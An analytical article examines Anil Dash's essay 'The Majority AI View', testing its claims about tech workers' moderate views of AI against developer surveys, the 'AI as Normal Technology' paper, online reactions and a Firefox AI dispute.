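# Anil Dash's essay "The Majority AI View"

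## What the essay says

The American technologist Anil Dash published *The Majority AI View*, an essay of about 800 words, on his website on 17 October 2025. He claims that most people in technical jobs share a moderate opinion of artificial intelligence. According to Dash, they think the technology is useful but badly overhyped, and they would like everyone to treat it like other software. He also claims that they are afraid to voice this opinion and that the public almost never hears it.

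Dash has blogged about technology and culture since 1999. He ran Fog Creek Software, a New York company that later renamed itself after its product Glitch, a website where people built small web applications by copying and altering existing ones. He also sat on the board of Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers. In *Settle down, nerds. AI is a normal technology*, a December 2025 episode of Stack Overflow's podcast, he said he had not worked as a programmer for many years. He therefore speaks about tech workers as a well-connected former executive.

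Dash writes about large language models (LLMs), programs trained on vast amounts of text that produce text or code in reply to instructions. OpenAI's ChatGPT brought LLMs to the general public at the end of 2022. By 2025 people arguing about where LLMs were heading had split into camps, which took their names from two documents published within two weeks of each other that April. *AI 2027*, by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors, describes a scenario in which AI systems overtake human beings within a few years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to take decades. In June, Prospect magazine called the Princeton paper important "if much less hyped".

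The mood shifted over the summer. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August to considerable disappointment, and in September Narayanan and Kapoor reported, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a surge of interest in their essay, including three opinion pieces in the *New York Times* within a month. They found the surge odd because their forecast had never depended on the quality of one product. Dash wrote his essay five or six weeks later, when investors were still investing heavily in AI and technology companies were still laying off staff.

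### The argument

Dash begins with the engineers and product managers who build things, contrasting them with the "big, loud billionaires" who usually speak for the industry. He writes on their behalf that "technologies like LLMs have utility", but that the hype, the pressure on everyone to use them and the refusal to hear valid criticism make it "very difficult to focus on legitimate uses".

That sentence makes four claims, and a reader could accept some and reject others. The claims are that LLMs are useful, that companies and investors overhype them, that people are being forced to use them, and that critics don't get a fair hearing. The third covers both managers who require staff to use LLMs and companies that push them into products nobody asked to change. A programmer who uses an LLM every day and resents her employer's usage targets agrees with Dash about usefulness and forced adoption,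 but she may think the excitement is fully deserved. Whether she belongs to his majority depends on how many of the four claims a member must accept.

Dash also objects to hype because it spoils a technology he likes. He told Stack Overflow that exaggerated claims provoke exaggerated criticism, until both sides are shouting and "the part that is real" drops out of the conversation.

He cites his own conversations as evidence that the opinion is common. "Virtually 100%" of the tech experts he talks to share it, a figure he put at "99.9%" in the December interview. He does not say how many people that is, where they work or how he came to talk to them. People who confide in a well-known critic of the big AI companies are likely to differ from people who don't, which would bias his sample. The title claims only a majority, which could hold despite a fair amount of bias, unlike near-unanimity.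 He is also inconsistent about who belongs to the group. The essay includes mid-level managers among those who hold the view and fear to voice it, but in Galaxy Brain's *The AI-Panic Cycle* (2026), an episode of a podcast from *The Atlantic*, Dash attributed it to workers, "not management or owners".

Dash blames the press for not reporting such a widespread view. He says mainstream and trade publications mostly repeat product stories from a handful of firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which he calls Big AI. When they cover criticism, it generally comes from outside the industry and concerns the harms those firms impose on everyone else. Dash considers that criticism valid, but it galls him that the press neglects insiders. He says "the first and most credible critiques of AI" came from employees of the big companies, who then lost their jobs for giving accurate warnings.

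He names none of them. The best-known case that fits is Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team. Google forced her out in December 2020, two years before ChatGPT existed, after a long dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models (MIT Technology Review, 2020). Her case supports Dash's order of events, since an insider warned early and lost her job. It fits less well with his complaint about the press, because MIT Technology Review could assume that its readers had already heard the story, and within two weeks more than 2,600 Google employees had signed a petition against the dismissal. If reporters are missing anyone, it is the engineer who finds the tool useful and the sales talk silly. Dash groups such engineers with the ousted critics, though the two hold different opinions and only the critics make news.

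Dash argues that the neglect limits what people imagine AI could be. In his view, AI companies don't have to take writers' and artists' work without consent. Developers could build systems that respect environmental commitments, and a few giant companies don't have to own them all. He writes that we get "the worst, most anti-social approaches" instead because "authoritarian extremists" run the platforms that introduced AI to the public.

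This is the most political part of the essay and the least supported. One working example would show that such systems are possible, but the essay contains none. It links to a May 2025 post in which Dash asks what "good" AI would look like. He returned to the question in 2026, in *Talking through the tech reckoning* and *Maybe it's time for lots of little indie AIs to take over*. The link between engineers' silence and the shape of the products is also weak. An engineer can think LLMs are useful and overhyped without caring how the companies obtained their training data, and hearing from more such engineers would not by itself change who owns the models.

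Last, Dash argues that fear explains why people so rarely voice an opinion that nearly everyone shares. He says managers and individual workers worry that anything short of cheerleading would be a "career-limiting move" in an industry of "enforced conformity". He accuses the industry's leaders of helping the government punish free speech and of firing people who dissent. Hundreds of thousands of technical staff have lost their jobs, often through gradual, repeated cuts, and he believes that companies handle the cuts brutally to frighten those who stay.

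The layoffs are a matter of record, though Dash gives no source for the number. He infers the employers' motive, and also the link between the cuts and silence about AI in particular, since frightened employees may keep quiet about many things. His explanation is coherent, and it describes what social scientists call preference falsification, in which people publicly state an opinion different from the one they hold privately. But it makes his main claim hard to test, because public enthusiasm and public silence fit it equally well. Only confidential answers, such as those in anonymous surveys, could count against it.

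Other tech workers praise AI loudly and often. Dash calls them "hustle bros" who repeat the company line on LinkedIn and other social media to gain a following, as they did for earlier fashions. He lists the blockchain, the shared ledger behind cryptocurrencies; Web3, a plan to rebuild online services on top of it; and the metaverse, a network of virtual worlds. He asks whether they still have ".ETH" after their names, a badge of enthusiasm for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The comparison gives a reason to discount the praise on social media, but it doesn't show how many enthusiasts there are. It also can't show that they are wrong this time, especially since Dash has already granted that LLMs are useful.

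The essay links to three other works: *AI as Normal Technology*, a YouTube video and Dash's own post on "good" AI. It cites no survey, quotes no workers, even anonymously, and gives no sourced figures. Dash reports firsthand only that the people he talks to agree with him and say so in private. The rest is his interpretation of an industry he knows well.

### Two meanings of "normal technology"

Dash writes that these workers want people to treat AI as a "normal technology", as Narayanan and Kapoor "so perfectly put it". He uses their phrase but little of their theory.

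Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase as a description of present AI, a prediction and a recommendation. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word does not mean minor. Their prediction about speed depends on separating four stages that people tend to lump together. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals and firms adopt the products, and then organisations, habits and laws change around them. Each stage has its own pace, and the last is slow. Electric dynamos were in use for nearly 40 years before factories gained much from them, because owners first had to redesign the whole building around the production line. Figures for AI use also call for caution. One study found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most used it rarely, and the total came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and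 Kapoor conclude from this that AI will transform the economy over decades.

They also expect people to stay in charge, with more and more jobs consisting of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. Auditing, monitoring, strict limits on what a system may access and switches that halt it when it passes a safety threshold can all keep a capable machine in check, they argue, even if nobody can guarantee that it shares human values. They consider "superintelligence" incoherent as people usually conceive it. In their view, power is what matters, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and humans have always added to theirs with tools. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. They call catastrophe from a system pursuing the wrong goals a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They offer all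 this as the median outcome, without claiming certainty.

The label is easy to read as a weaker claim, and a reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of short reviews of legal scholarship, expected it to produce "constructive misinterpretation". Narayanan and Kapoor tried to prevent this in their September guide. They explained that the title reads "AI as normal technology", not "AI as *a* normal technology", because they were not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They also did not regard themselves as sceptics. They expect slow effects even if the technology itself improves fast. When Dash used the phrase a month later, he included the "a".

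Dash never defines "normal technology" in the essay, beyond asking that AI face the "same critiques and controls" as other technologies and telling enthusiasts that "it's just tech". When the host of Galaxy Brain asked him for a definition in February 2026, he said that people judge a normal technology by its "suitability to task". Programmers, he explained, write down what would count as success, try the tool and see whether it passes. A tool that passes 80% of the tests may have potential, and one that passes none is wrong for the job. Email and spreadsheets are normal in this sense. He added that no one had to force office workers to use spreadsheets, and that everybody would find it absurd to be ordered to write emails in one.

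Dash's best illustration is a story he told Stack Overflow, pieced together from what younger workers tell him. A team has a script, a short program for a routine task, that has run without trouble for years. The boss wants to replace it with an LLM. The script is deterministic, meaning that it does the same thing every time it gets the same input, whereas an LLM's output can vary. The LLM would cost more to run and be harder to fix, and even if it worked on the first day, it might stop working unpredictably. "Don't put a fuzzy tool on a non-fuzzy problem", Dash says. The boss insists because the company has to be able to say it uses AI, and the employee goes along with it because a promotion or a job is at stake.

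The same rule can favour using an LLM, as it did for Dash's own programming. He told the podcast that AI coding tools had brought him back to programming for pleasure, because he could now build far more in the four hours he had free on a weekend. He was making the visible parts of web pages, he could read the code the tools produced, and a mistake was unlikely to open a security hole.

A reader can accept this rule and reject the Princeton forecast. An engineer who expects AI to upend the economy within five years, or even believes in superintelligence, can still leave the script alone today because it works and the LLM would make it worse. Dash's test covers one task and the tools available now, not how soon better tools will arrive. If LLMs began to pass it for nearly every task, an engineer following his rule would hand the work over at once, and any delay would have to come from the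 habits, institutions and laws that Narayanan and Kapoor write about.

The two ideas conflict in one respect. Suppose a factory owner replaced his steam engine with an electric motor and kept only what passed a test on the existing shop floor. He might well have rejected the motor, because its advantages appeared after the factory was redesigned. Dash's rule protects workers from bad substitutions, but it can undervalue a technology that helps only when the work around it changes, which Narayanan and Kapoor say is true of the important ones. So even wide agreement with Dash within a tech company would not amount to support for slow change.

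Dash was trying to help people in that employee's position. He told Stack Overflow that he kept hearing from people early in their careers or in middle management who felt they had to "pretend like an LLM is the right tool for the job". Unlike them, he could object safely. He wanted to write something they could pass on to a boss, from someone whose career looked "moderately respectable".

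## Do most people in tech think this, and are they afraid to say so?

Dash has described the majority view in at least five ways since October 2025, changing both who holds it and what they think. In the essay, he wrote that "virtually 100%" of the tech experts he talked to accepted all four of his claims, about usefulness, hype, forced adoption and ignored criticism. A month later he was master of ceremonies at the Mozilla Festival in Barcelona, which draws supporters of the organisation behind the Firefox browser. In *I know you don’t want them to want AI, but…*, Dash (2025) reported that virtually everyone there shared "some version" of the view, which he now described as the belief that LLMs can be interesting but that the big technology companies, and Big AI above all, are "decidedly awful". This summary no longer mentioned hype, and committed Mozilla supporters are unlikely to be fond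 of large technology companies anyway.

In December Dash raised the figure to 99.9% of the coders, product people and designers he talked to, but Stack Overflow recorded him summing up their opinion as only a request: "can we just be normal about this?" On Galaxy Brain in February 2026 he claimed only a majority, of workers and not managers or owners. He said they thought AI was powerful and useful, but so overhyped that it was hard to use well. In August, Dash (2026) linked to the essay in *Why shaming people about AI slop isn't enough to stop Big AI* as evidence of a consensus in "the arts, design and creative disciplines" against the look of AI-generated work, and named coding as the one creative field that is broadly an exception. The essay was about engineers and product managers and didn't discuss taste in images, so he was now citing it for another group's opinion on another subject.

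The February version is the easiest to defend because it requires only half the workforce to accept two of the four claims. A fair test would combine February's lower number with October's full opinion, by measuring whether more than half of non-managerial technical workers accept all four claims.

We can't tell from Dash's conversations whether most people in tech hold this view, however many he has had. Suppose 60% of tech workers hold it and are five times as likely as the rest to raise it with him. Then 88% of what he hears would be agreement. If only 30% held the view, the figure would still be 68%. But self-selection has limits as an explanation. For Dash to hear agreement 99% of the time when the true figure is 60%, people who agree would have to be 66 times as likely to speak to him. Either real support is well above 60%, or people who disagree almost never bring it up with him, or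 "virtually 100%" is a figure of speech.

Suppose 80% of workers accept each of the four claims. If the same people accept all four, the whole view has 80% support. If a different 20% reject each claim, only 20% accept the whole view. If the answers are unrelated to one another, the share is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A survey that measures support for each claim separately, and finds it equal, can guarantee that a majority accepts all four only if that support exceeds 87.5%.

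### The surveys

Stack Overflow has surveyed people who write code every year since 2011. Its *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) reports more than 49,000 responses, and its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports 30,903. The survey includes a question on how favourable people are towards using AI tools in their work, which is a fairly direct test of Dash's first claim. Of the 14,428 people who answered it in 2026, 32% were very favourable, 30% somewhat favourable, 15% neutral and 21.5% unfavourable.

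Favourable opinion was above 70% in 2023 and 2024, then dropped to 60% in the 2025 survey, a few months before Dash wrote. Meanwhile, the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). One would expect this pattern if the tools were helpful but fell short of what companies had promised. Late adopters may also have been less keen to begin with, or their employers may have pushed them to use the tools. The decline in favourable opinion stopped in 2026, at 62%. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) puts the figure at 71% among daily users, though people who like a tool also use it more.

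Trust in AI appears to have risen much more than opinion of it, but most of the rise probably comes from new answer options in Stack Overflow's survey. In 2025, 33% of developers trusted the accuracy of AI output and 46% distrusted it. In 2026, Stack Overflow announced that more than 87% had "some level of trust". That year, people could say that they trusted AI when they could easily verify the output (48%), for low-risk tasks only (16%), or for many tasks but not important decisions (16%). Stack Overflow counts all of these as trust, but a developer who checks every line might well have chosen "distrust" a year earlier.

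Only 7% of respondents trusted AI for many tasks including important decisions, and 12% didn't trust it for most tasks. The remaining 81% or so trusted it under some conditions. This is the best survey evidence for the temperament Dash describes, and it resembles his own rule of judging a tool by the job. It doesn't show whether developers think AI is overhyped, because a developer can check today's output carefully and still believe what AI companies promise for next year.

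Developers look more divided when the question goes beyond their own work. Devographics' *State of Devs 2026* (2026) asked "what is your overall opinion regarding AI?" and offered nine answers, from "100% negative" to "100% positive". Between July and September, 4,866 people answered. Its table shows 50% positive, 39% negative and 11% neutral, although the accompanying text puts the negative share at 42%. Some 30% chose "negative" or something stronger, 35% chose one of the three middle options, and 35% chose "positive" or something stronger.

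Favourable opinion was 12 points lower than in the Stack Overflow survey of the same year. This may be because the two surveys had different kinds of respondents. The wording could matter too, since a developer can like her coding tool and dislike what the industry is doing with AI, as Dash would expect many to do. The spread of answers is harder for him to explain. Someone who finds AI useful and overhyped could give almost any of the nine answers, but if nearly everyone shared one moderate opinion, more answers should have been near the middle.

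Dash also includes product managers and designers, whom surveys of programmers mostly miss. *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026) covered a wider range of tech jobs, including founders. Of its respondents, 82% said AI was making them measurably more productive, 49% felt "amplified" by it (able to do more and do it better), and 19% felt destabilised or diminished. Most (77%) chose at least one positive and one negative emotion about AI. That fits Dash's picture of a "nuanced" workforce, but the most common worry was that employers would expect more work for the same pay (51%). People usually worry about that when a tool works and the employer keeps the benefit, not when they think the tool is oversold.

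Answers about productivity also need caution. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran an experiment with early-2025 tools in which developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The Next Web reported, in an article on developers who refuse to work without AI, that METR could not repeat the experiment. The developers' refusal suggests that many programmers now want the tools without any boss insisting, though it doesn't prove that the tools save time.

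None of these surveys asked whether AI is overhyped, so the evidence for Dash's second claim is indirect. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by Atlassian, which sells software to development teams. The share of developers who reported saving ten or more hours a week with AI fell from 68% to 26% in a year, and only 28% noticed less friction in their work than before AI. Because the tools were improving during that time, such a steep drop suggests that the earlier answers were inflated, or that people had stopped counting savings they now took for granted. Salivio's *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills* (2026) describes a European survey by the job site DevITJobs, which received 15,729 responses. Although 94% said their workplace already used AI tools, 82% still thought learning to code was worthwhile. This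 suggests that few of them expect programming skill to become worthless soon, as the boldest forecasts predict.

The evidence on forced adoption is more direct. *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* (Sugue, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 developers in five countries by the software consultancy Adaptavist. To meet their organisation's expectations, 52% said they used AI more often than necessary. 47% said their employers judged them on how much they used AI rather than on the quality of their work, and 58% said AI use was becoming a formal performance measure. These figures support Dash's third claim for about half of developers, which is a large share but well short of nearly all.

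His fourth claim, that the industry ignores valid criticism, has no survey behind it at all.

Many of these respondents also volunteered. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to take part. It also notes that in 2026 Stack Overflow changed its question about AI use from the "development process" to a person's whole "role at work", which makes the newest usage figure hard to compare with older ones. beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* describes a 2026 survey of 7,258 developers whose organizers expect surveys about AI to attract people who "already use and care about AI". That would make opinion look more favorable than it is. Atlassian and Adaptavist make their money from companies worried about how their developers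 work.

If the 62% who favour using AI and the 52% who overuse it to please their employers came from one population, between 14% and 52% of that population would be in both groups. They came from different samples, so even that range is rough. Many workers certainly fit Dash's description of the typical worker, who likes the tool and is under pressure to use it too much. But the surveys can't establish that these workers are the majority, and nobody has yet surveyed them about hype or how the industry treats its critics.

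### Fear

Dash says people hide this view because they fear for their careers. If so, this is what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. We could test this by checking whether people sound more sceptical when they answer the same question anonymously than when they sign their names.

None of the surveys compared what people think with what they say openly. A list experiment, which social scientists use to measure sensitive opinions, would come close. Researchers show one random group four harmless statements and a second group the same four plus "AI is overhyped". Each person reports only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. The difference between the two averages gives the share who agree with the extra statement, without revealing who they are. Researchers could then ask a third group directly, with names attached, and see how far agreement fell.

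The available anonymous answers only partly support Dash. Stack Overflow publishes its responses without identifying information, so respondents have little reason to try to please a manager. Yet 32% called themselves very favourable, so some of the public enthusiasm must be sincere. On Reddit and the programmers' forum Hacker News, where people often use pseudonyms, 404 Media found growing disillusion among developers whose employers require them to use AI. They complained of flawed output, the time they spent fixing it and the loss of their own skills. But people go to forums partly to complain, and satisfied programmers have less reason to post.

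There is better evidence that people use AI for show. Sugue reported that half of the developers in the Adaptavist survey used AI mainly to show management that they were adopting it, and that 37% worried they could lose their jobs if they didn't use it. IT Brew's *Developers fear performance evaluations based on AI data* describes a survey of 700 practitioners and managers for the software company Harness, in which 54% of developers feared reviews tied to their AI use. According to The Next Web, Amazon staff gamed an internal leaderboard of AI use by running agents excessively, which raised costs until the company shut the leaderboard down. These people resemble the employee in Dash's story who goes along with replacing a working script. But they fear the consequences of not using AI, while Dash's claim is about the consequences of criticising it, and a programmer can inflate her usage figures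 and still complain freely to her colleagues.

Some employers have made the threat explicit. In April 2025 Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff that using AI was now a basic expectation, that performance reviews would include questions about it, and that teams wanting more people must first show why AI couldn't do the work. That August Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had fired engineers who had not started using AI coding tools by his deadline and had no good reason. Dash told Galaxy Brain that companies attach an implicit threat to almost every large rollout. Both cases support him, but two well-known chief executives are too few to establish "almost every", and Armstrong punished people for not trying the tools rather than for their opinions.

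The layoffs make any such threat more credible. Dash told the podcast that half a million tech workers had lost their jobs since ChatGPT appeared. Devographics found that a quarter of its respondents had been through a layoff at some point in their careers, and nearly a tenth of all respondents had been through one in the previous nine months. Over a quarter expected to have to change careers within five years. These people have good reason to be careful about what they say at work, but nobody asked them whether they are more careful about AI than about pay or a bad manager.

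The clearest case of fear affecting speech comes from Amazon. In November 2025, a month after the company announced plans to cut about 14,000 corporate jobs, more than 1,000 employees anonymously signed an open letter against its "warp-speed" approach to AI. They evidently wanted the public to hear them without their managers knowing who they were, as Dash would predict. Their opinion fits his account less well, since they warned of damage to democracy, jobs and the climate, which is a much stronger criticism than calling a useful product overhyped.

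By the following autumn, workers seemed more willing to speak. Merchant (2026), in *The real AI jobs apocalypse*, wrote that workers across the United States were turning against AI and were "increasingly outspoken about it". He was writing about workers in general, not only those in tech, and he drew on a report from Glassdoor, a site best known for anonymous reviews of employers. If he is right, people have become less afraid to speak, or have at least found places where they can do so with little risk.

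Social pressure can also hide favorable views of AI, as Dash himself has described. At the Mozilla Festival, he found people reluctant to admit aloud that hundreds of millions of users choose AI tools freely. In his August post, he argued that shaming people for using AI rarely stops them and "just makes them quieter about it". So an engineer may exaggerate her enthusiasm in front of her boss and play it down among friends who are illustrators. Someone who meets her in the second setting, as a well-known critic of Big AI often would, might conclude that she was hiding doubts at work, when she was actually hiding from her friends how much she liked the tool.

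### Dissent inside the AI companies

The most public dissent of 2026 came from people who build the most advanced systems, and few of them wanted AI treated as a normal technology. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company, calling its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released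 safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

Dash and these employees agree that the companies deserve more criticism than they get, but they disagree sharply about the technology. Dash tells enthusiasts that "it's just tech", while the people Axios described fear that it is already too dangerous to release. Someone with that fear can't also hold the majority view, because she thinks the most alarming statements about AI may be true, and Dash attributes such statements to hype. Staff at two companies are too few to overturn a majority across the industry, but the share who hold the majority view can't be close to 100% unless Dash leaves these employees out. It would be strange to exclude the people who make AI from a count of what insiders think about it.

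They also complicate the claim about fear. Coxon and Robinson made their criticisms as they left, as one would expect if it were hard to speak out and stay. Yet Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade, while still working there. He also judged current models to be low-risk. At that company, at least, a senior employee could say something far more alarming than "AI is overhyped" and keep his job, but this might not reassure a junior programmer elsewhere who has to meet a usage target.

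## How readers and critics answered

Most people who shared the essay agreed with it. Link blogs quoted Dash's line telling enthusiasts to stop being "so goddamn creepy and weird about the technology". A blog for network engineers recommended it in *Worth Reading*, adding that many engineers would call AI products useful "when used correctly, but way overhyped". In June 2026, a reader posting on bubbles.town called it "my absolute favorite take on AI" and claimed to read it every day, or twice on bad days.

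Journalists treated the essay as a report on the workforce, though it rests on Dash's conversations. Tangermann's *What Tech Insiders Actually Think of AI Is Extremely Revealing*, published on the website Futurism, set it beside an interview with Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had just said that AI agents didn't work yet. Karpathy's remarks support Dash's claim that AI is overhyped. They are weaker support for his claim that tech workers are afraid to say so, since Karpathy spoke openly on a podcast, though someone that famous has little to lose. In November a caption in The Star's *Technologists to AI cheerleaders* attributed Dash's view to the vast majority of "those in the trenches building AI". Dash had written about engineers and product managers throughout the tech industry, most of whom build something else. Some Anthropic and OpenAI employees, who do build AI, expressed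 far more alarming opinions in 2026.

Hardly anyone has criticised the essay at length under their own name. Named writers have mostly argued with Dash's later posts, especially one about the Firefox browser. Most objections to the essay itself come from an October 2025 discussion on Hacker News, where readers can't check who the commenters are or where they work.

### Is the hype deserved?

One programmer in the thread wrote that the "hype is justified". They said they rarely wrote code by hand any more, no longer had to trace data through a codebase or hunt for the cause of a deadlock (two parts of a program each waiting for the other), and got more done in the same time than a year earlier. They doubted that most tech experts were "struggling to find the utility" of LLMs.

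Dash never said LLMs were useless. His summary of the majority view begins by granting that they are useful, and one commenter told another that the two of them could not have read the same article. A further comment pointed to Dash's words "very difficult to focus on legitimate uses". Dash blames this difficulty on the hype, the pressure and the refusal to listen, not on the tools, though on its own the phrase can sound like a complaint that uses are hard to find.

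The programmer's experience counts against Dash's second claim, that AI is overhyped. If LLMs changed a skilled job that much in a year, some of the promises that had sounded absurd were not. But an excellent tool can still be oversold, because hype depends on the gap between what sellers promise and what buyers get, and this comment describes only what one buyer got. Another reader asked how big the codebase was, which is a fair question because a tool that works well on a small project may work poorly on a large one.

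Another reader accepted that AI "works as a normal tech now" but thought it might eventually improve itself, surpass human abilities and function without people, "in a way that cars and toasters do not". Dash could agree with all of this without changing his advice about the present, because he judges a tool only by whether it does today's job.

His request that AI face the "same critiques and controls" as other technology is harder to defend. Governments require driving licences and crash tests because cars are dangerous in familiar ways. A system that could improve itself would need checks that other technology doesn't, such as limits on how far it may alter its successors. Anyone who thinks such a system is even fairly likely has a reason to treat AI as a special case, and Dash offers no argument against them. Narayanan and Kapoor offer one in their case for outside controls, but Dash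 borrowed their phrase without the argument.

Several readers argued about whether new technologies need hype to spread. One who liked the essay said every major technology had needed it. The internet existed for decades before the public knew what to do with it, and the American online service AOL brought it into homes with an almost manic campaign of free trial CDs. Early personal computers such as the Apple II were expensive, clunky and short of practical software, and the market might never have matured without the evangelism around them.

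Another reader answered with counterexamples: people queued for the first iPhone, Gmail had a waiting list, and Tesla sold electric cars faster than it could make them. By contrast, AI icons were blinking in several of the reader's apps, "begging to be used", which looked to the reader like companies trying to justify the billions they had already spent.

The counterexamples prove less than they seem to. The iPhone queues formed after months of publicity, so they show that people wanted the phone, but not that Apple sold it without hype. AI has had eager customers too, and Dash himself points out how many people use ChatGPT by choice. The blinking icons come from companies adding AI to products that people already use for something else. One commenter offered an innocent explanation for the icons, which was that it is hard to get people to try a new interface in a familiar product. The commenter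 said that Google puts its AI answer above the search results, where people already look, while Facebook Messenger has to rely on an icon in the corner.

Another defender of hype argued that organisations nearly always prefer to do nothing, because "No one gets fired for suggesting no change". The commenter thought that useful technology spreads only if salespeople persistently sell it and whole industries change their habits, and expected this to take decades and several booms and busts. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect adoption to take decades, but the commenter used the slowness to excuse the excitement Dash complains about. Someone replied that nobody urgently needs AI. If it is a normal technology with some legitimate uses, the people who have those uses can discover it slowly, and a frenzied push only does damage. Someone else doubted that the rapid spread of earlier technologies had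 been worth it, given the automated surveillance and "attention farming" that followed.

The AOL example is a better defence of excitement than of compulsion, because a household could throw the disc away, while an employee can't ignore a performance review that counts how often she uses AI. So even if new technologies do need some hype, Dash's objection to forced adoption stands.

One reader called the essay a straw man, because few of the people they talked to outside tech believed the hype. But Dash is correcting the belief that everyone who works in tech is convinced by AI, which even someone who thinks AI is oversold can hold. Another commenter, who also lived outside the San Francisco Bay Area, said that almost every tech person they knew held roughly the view Dash describes, while people outside tech tended to assume that AI could do every job except the ones they understood well.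 If that is common, people doubt the claims about their own work and believe the rest. Both readers were generalising from people they knew, as Dash had, and others in the thread noticed the problem. One said the essay fitted what they wanted to believe and asked for "good polls", and another remarked drily that the people Dash talks to seemed "like a legitimate population sample".

### Pressure and power

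Several comments support Dash on the pressure to use AI at work. One programmer wrote that it was no longer enough to praise AI, because employees had to be "seen enthusiastically using AI as much as possible". A colleague had written code that relied on this programmer's library, a set of ready-made functions, but the code didn't work. Cursor, an AI code editor, couldn't fix it, and the colleague didn't understand the code well enough to try, so the programmer was now dealing with the bug. This is one anecdote, but it suggests a problem that usage figures wouldn't show, since the colleague gets credit for using AI while someone else has to fix the code.

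In *Fear of sharing AI opinions in the workplace*, Sal, a manager at a large company, describes having this fear. Sal found the essay through another blogger's list of links for May and wrote, "I feel this, big time, and admit my cowardice." The feeling was new in Sal's career. Dash counted managers like Sal in the essay but later left them out. Sal's post gives no surname or employer, perhaps because of this fear.

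Readers on Hacker News disagreed with Dash about where the pressure comes from. He blames the politics of the people at the top and thinks they want to frighten their staff. A few commenters also suspected a common aim, such as getting rid of workers, but others gave more ordinary reasons for chief executives to behave alike. They argued that an executive who does what everyone else is doing avoids blame if it goes wrong. They also said that a start-up has to look "AI-first" to keep its investors, a company with a poor quarter can reassure shareholders by mentioning AI, and one that hired too many people in 2021 and 2022 can use AI to explain its layoffs.

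Executives who were only imitating others would give the same orders without intending to punish dissent. This matters to an employee deciding whether to speak, because a boss who is following a fashion may listen to an objection. Dash may also be right about some executives and the commenters right about most. Nobody in the discussion had evidence beyond their own experience.

The most hostile comment accepted much of what Dash wrote but called it a distraction. The commenter argued that nobody can have the better kinds of AI Dash imagines while the people he calls extremists are in charge. The commenter compared this to hoping for a wonderful machine gun that people would use only on tin cans, when those who decide what guns to make want guns that kill. In the commenter's view, it doesn't matter how many engineers disagree with the tycoons, because the tycoons "still have the money and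 still call the shots". The commenter would put outsiders' complaints about concentrated wealth and power first and leave the engineers' technical complaints for later.

Dash gives no good answer to this in the essay. He reminds tech workers that "there are a lot more of us", but numbers help only if people can act together, and he doesn't mention unions, strikes, votes or refusing to do the work. Another reader complained more mildly that he describes the present and a better future "without a path towards there". Others replied that a writer can point out a problem without solving it. That's true, but Dash also claims that listening to the majority would open up better kinds of AI, and to support that claim he needs to explain how it would happen.

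Still, the commenter exaggerates the owners' power. Owners decide what their companies sell, but they need engineers to make it and customers to use it, and outsiders can make alternatives. Dash chose that last option, and he had to defend it a month later.

### The Firefox dispute

On 13 November 2025 Mozilla announced that it was building an AI assistant into Firefox, as a third kind of window beside the normal and private ones. It said the feature would be opt-in and invited people to help shape it on a forum. The Brazilian blogger Rodrigo Ghedin read the replies and the next day published *I think nobody wants AI in Firefox, Mozilla* on Manual do Usuário. All 52 people who had responded by then rejected the idea. Ghedin admitted that they might be "just a noisy minority" and that Mozilla probably knew its users better than he did. He also argued that Firefox would be competing with richer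 companies whose users were less hostile to AI, while annoying the people who had stayed with it. The first two comments under his post came from readers who did want AI in Firefox.

Dash replied the same day. He agreed that the big AI companies had given people good reasons to reject their products, and that employers and software makers were forcing AI on many users. But hundreds of millions of people were also choosing these tools, and he asked which browser the critics thought those people should use. He compared these AI users to Internet Explorer users twenty years earlier, who put up with poor security and endless pop-up ads because the browser came with their computers. Enthusiasts promoted Firefox, which was safer and had tabs, instead of calling those users fools. Many enthusiasts did so even though they never visited the sites with the worst pop-ups. Dash argued that people who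 hate AI should likewise want Firefox to protect the privacy of friends who use AI, especially now that OpenAI had released Atlas, a browser he considered hostile to the web.

He proposed that Mozilla market Firefox as "The best AI browser for people who hate Big AI", warn users about what chatbots do with their data, and welcome versions that run an LLM on the user's computer. He also wanted a button to shut off every AI feature, though he was rude about the "tiny percentage" who wanted it. He wrote that scolding users had not worked and would not work. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had already quoted him in September saying that he agreed with the substance of almost every common criticism of AI but that "condescending rants" had done nothing to slow its adoption. He argued the point again in *Why shaming people about AI slop isn’t enough to stop Big AI*.

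Dash was right that 52 volunteers on a Mozilla forum can't speak for Firefox users. He complained that such people are "convinced they're the whole world". But he had made the same kind of inference in his essay a month earlier.

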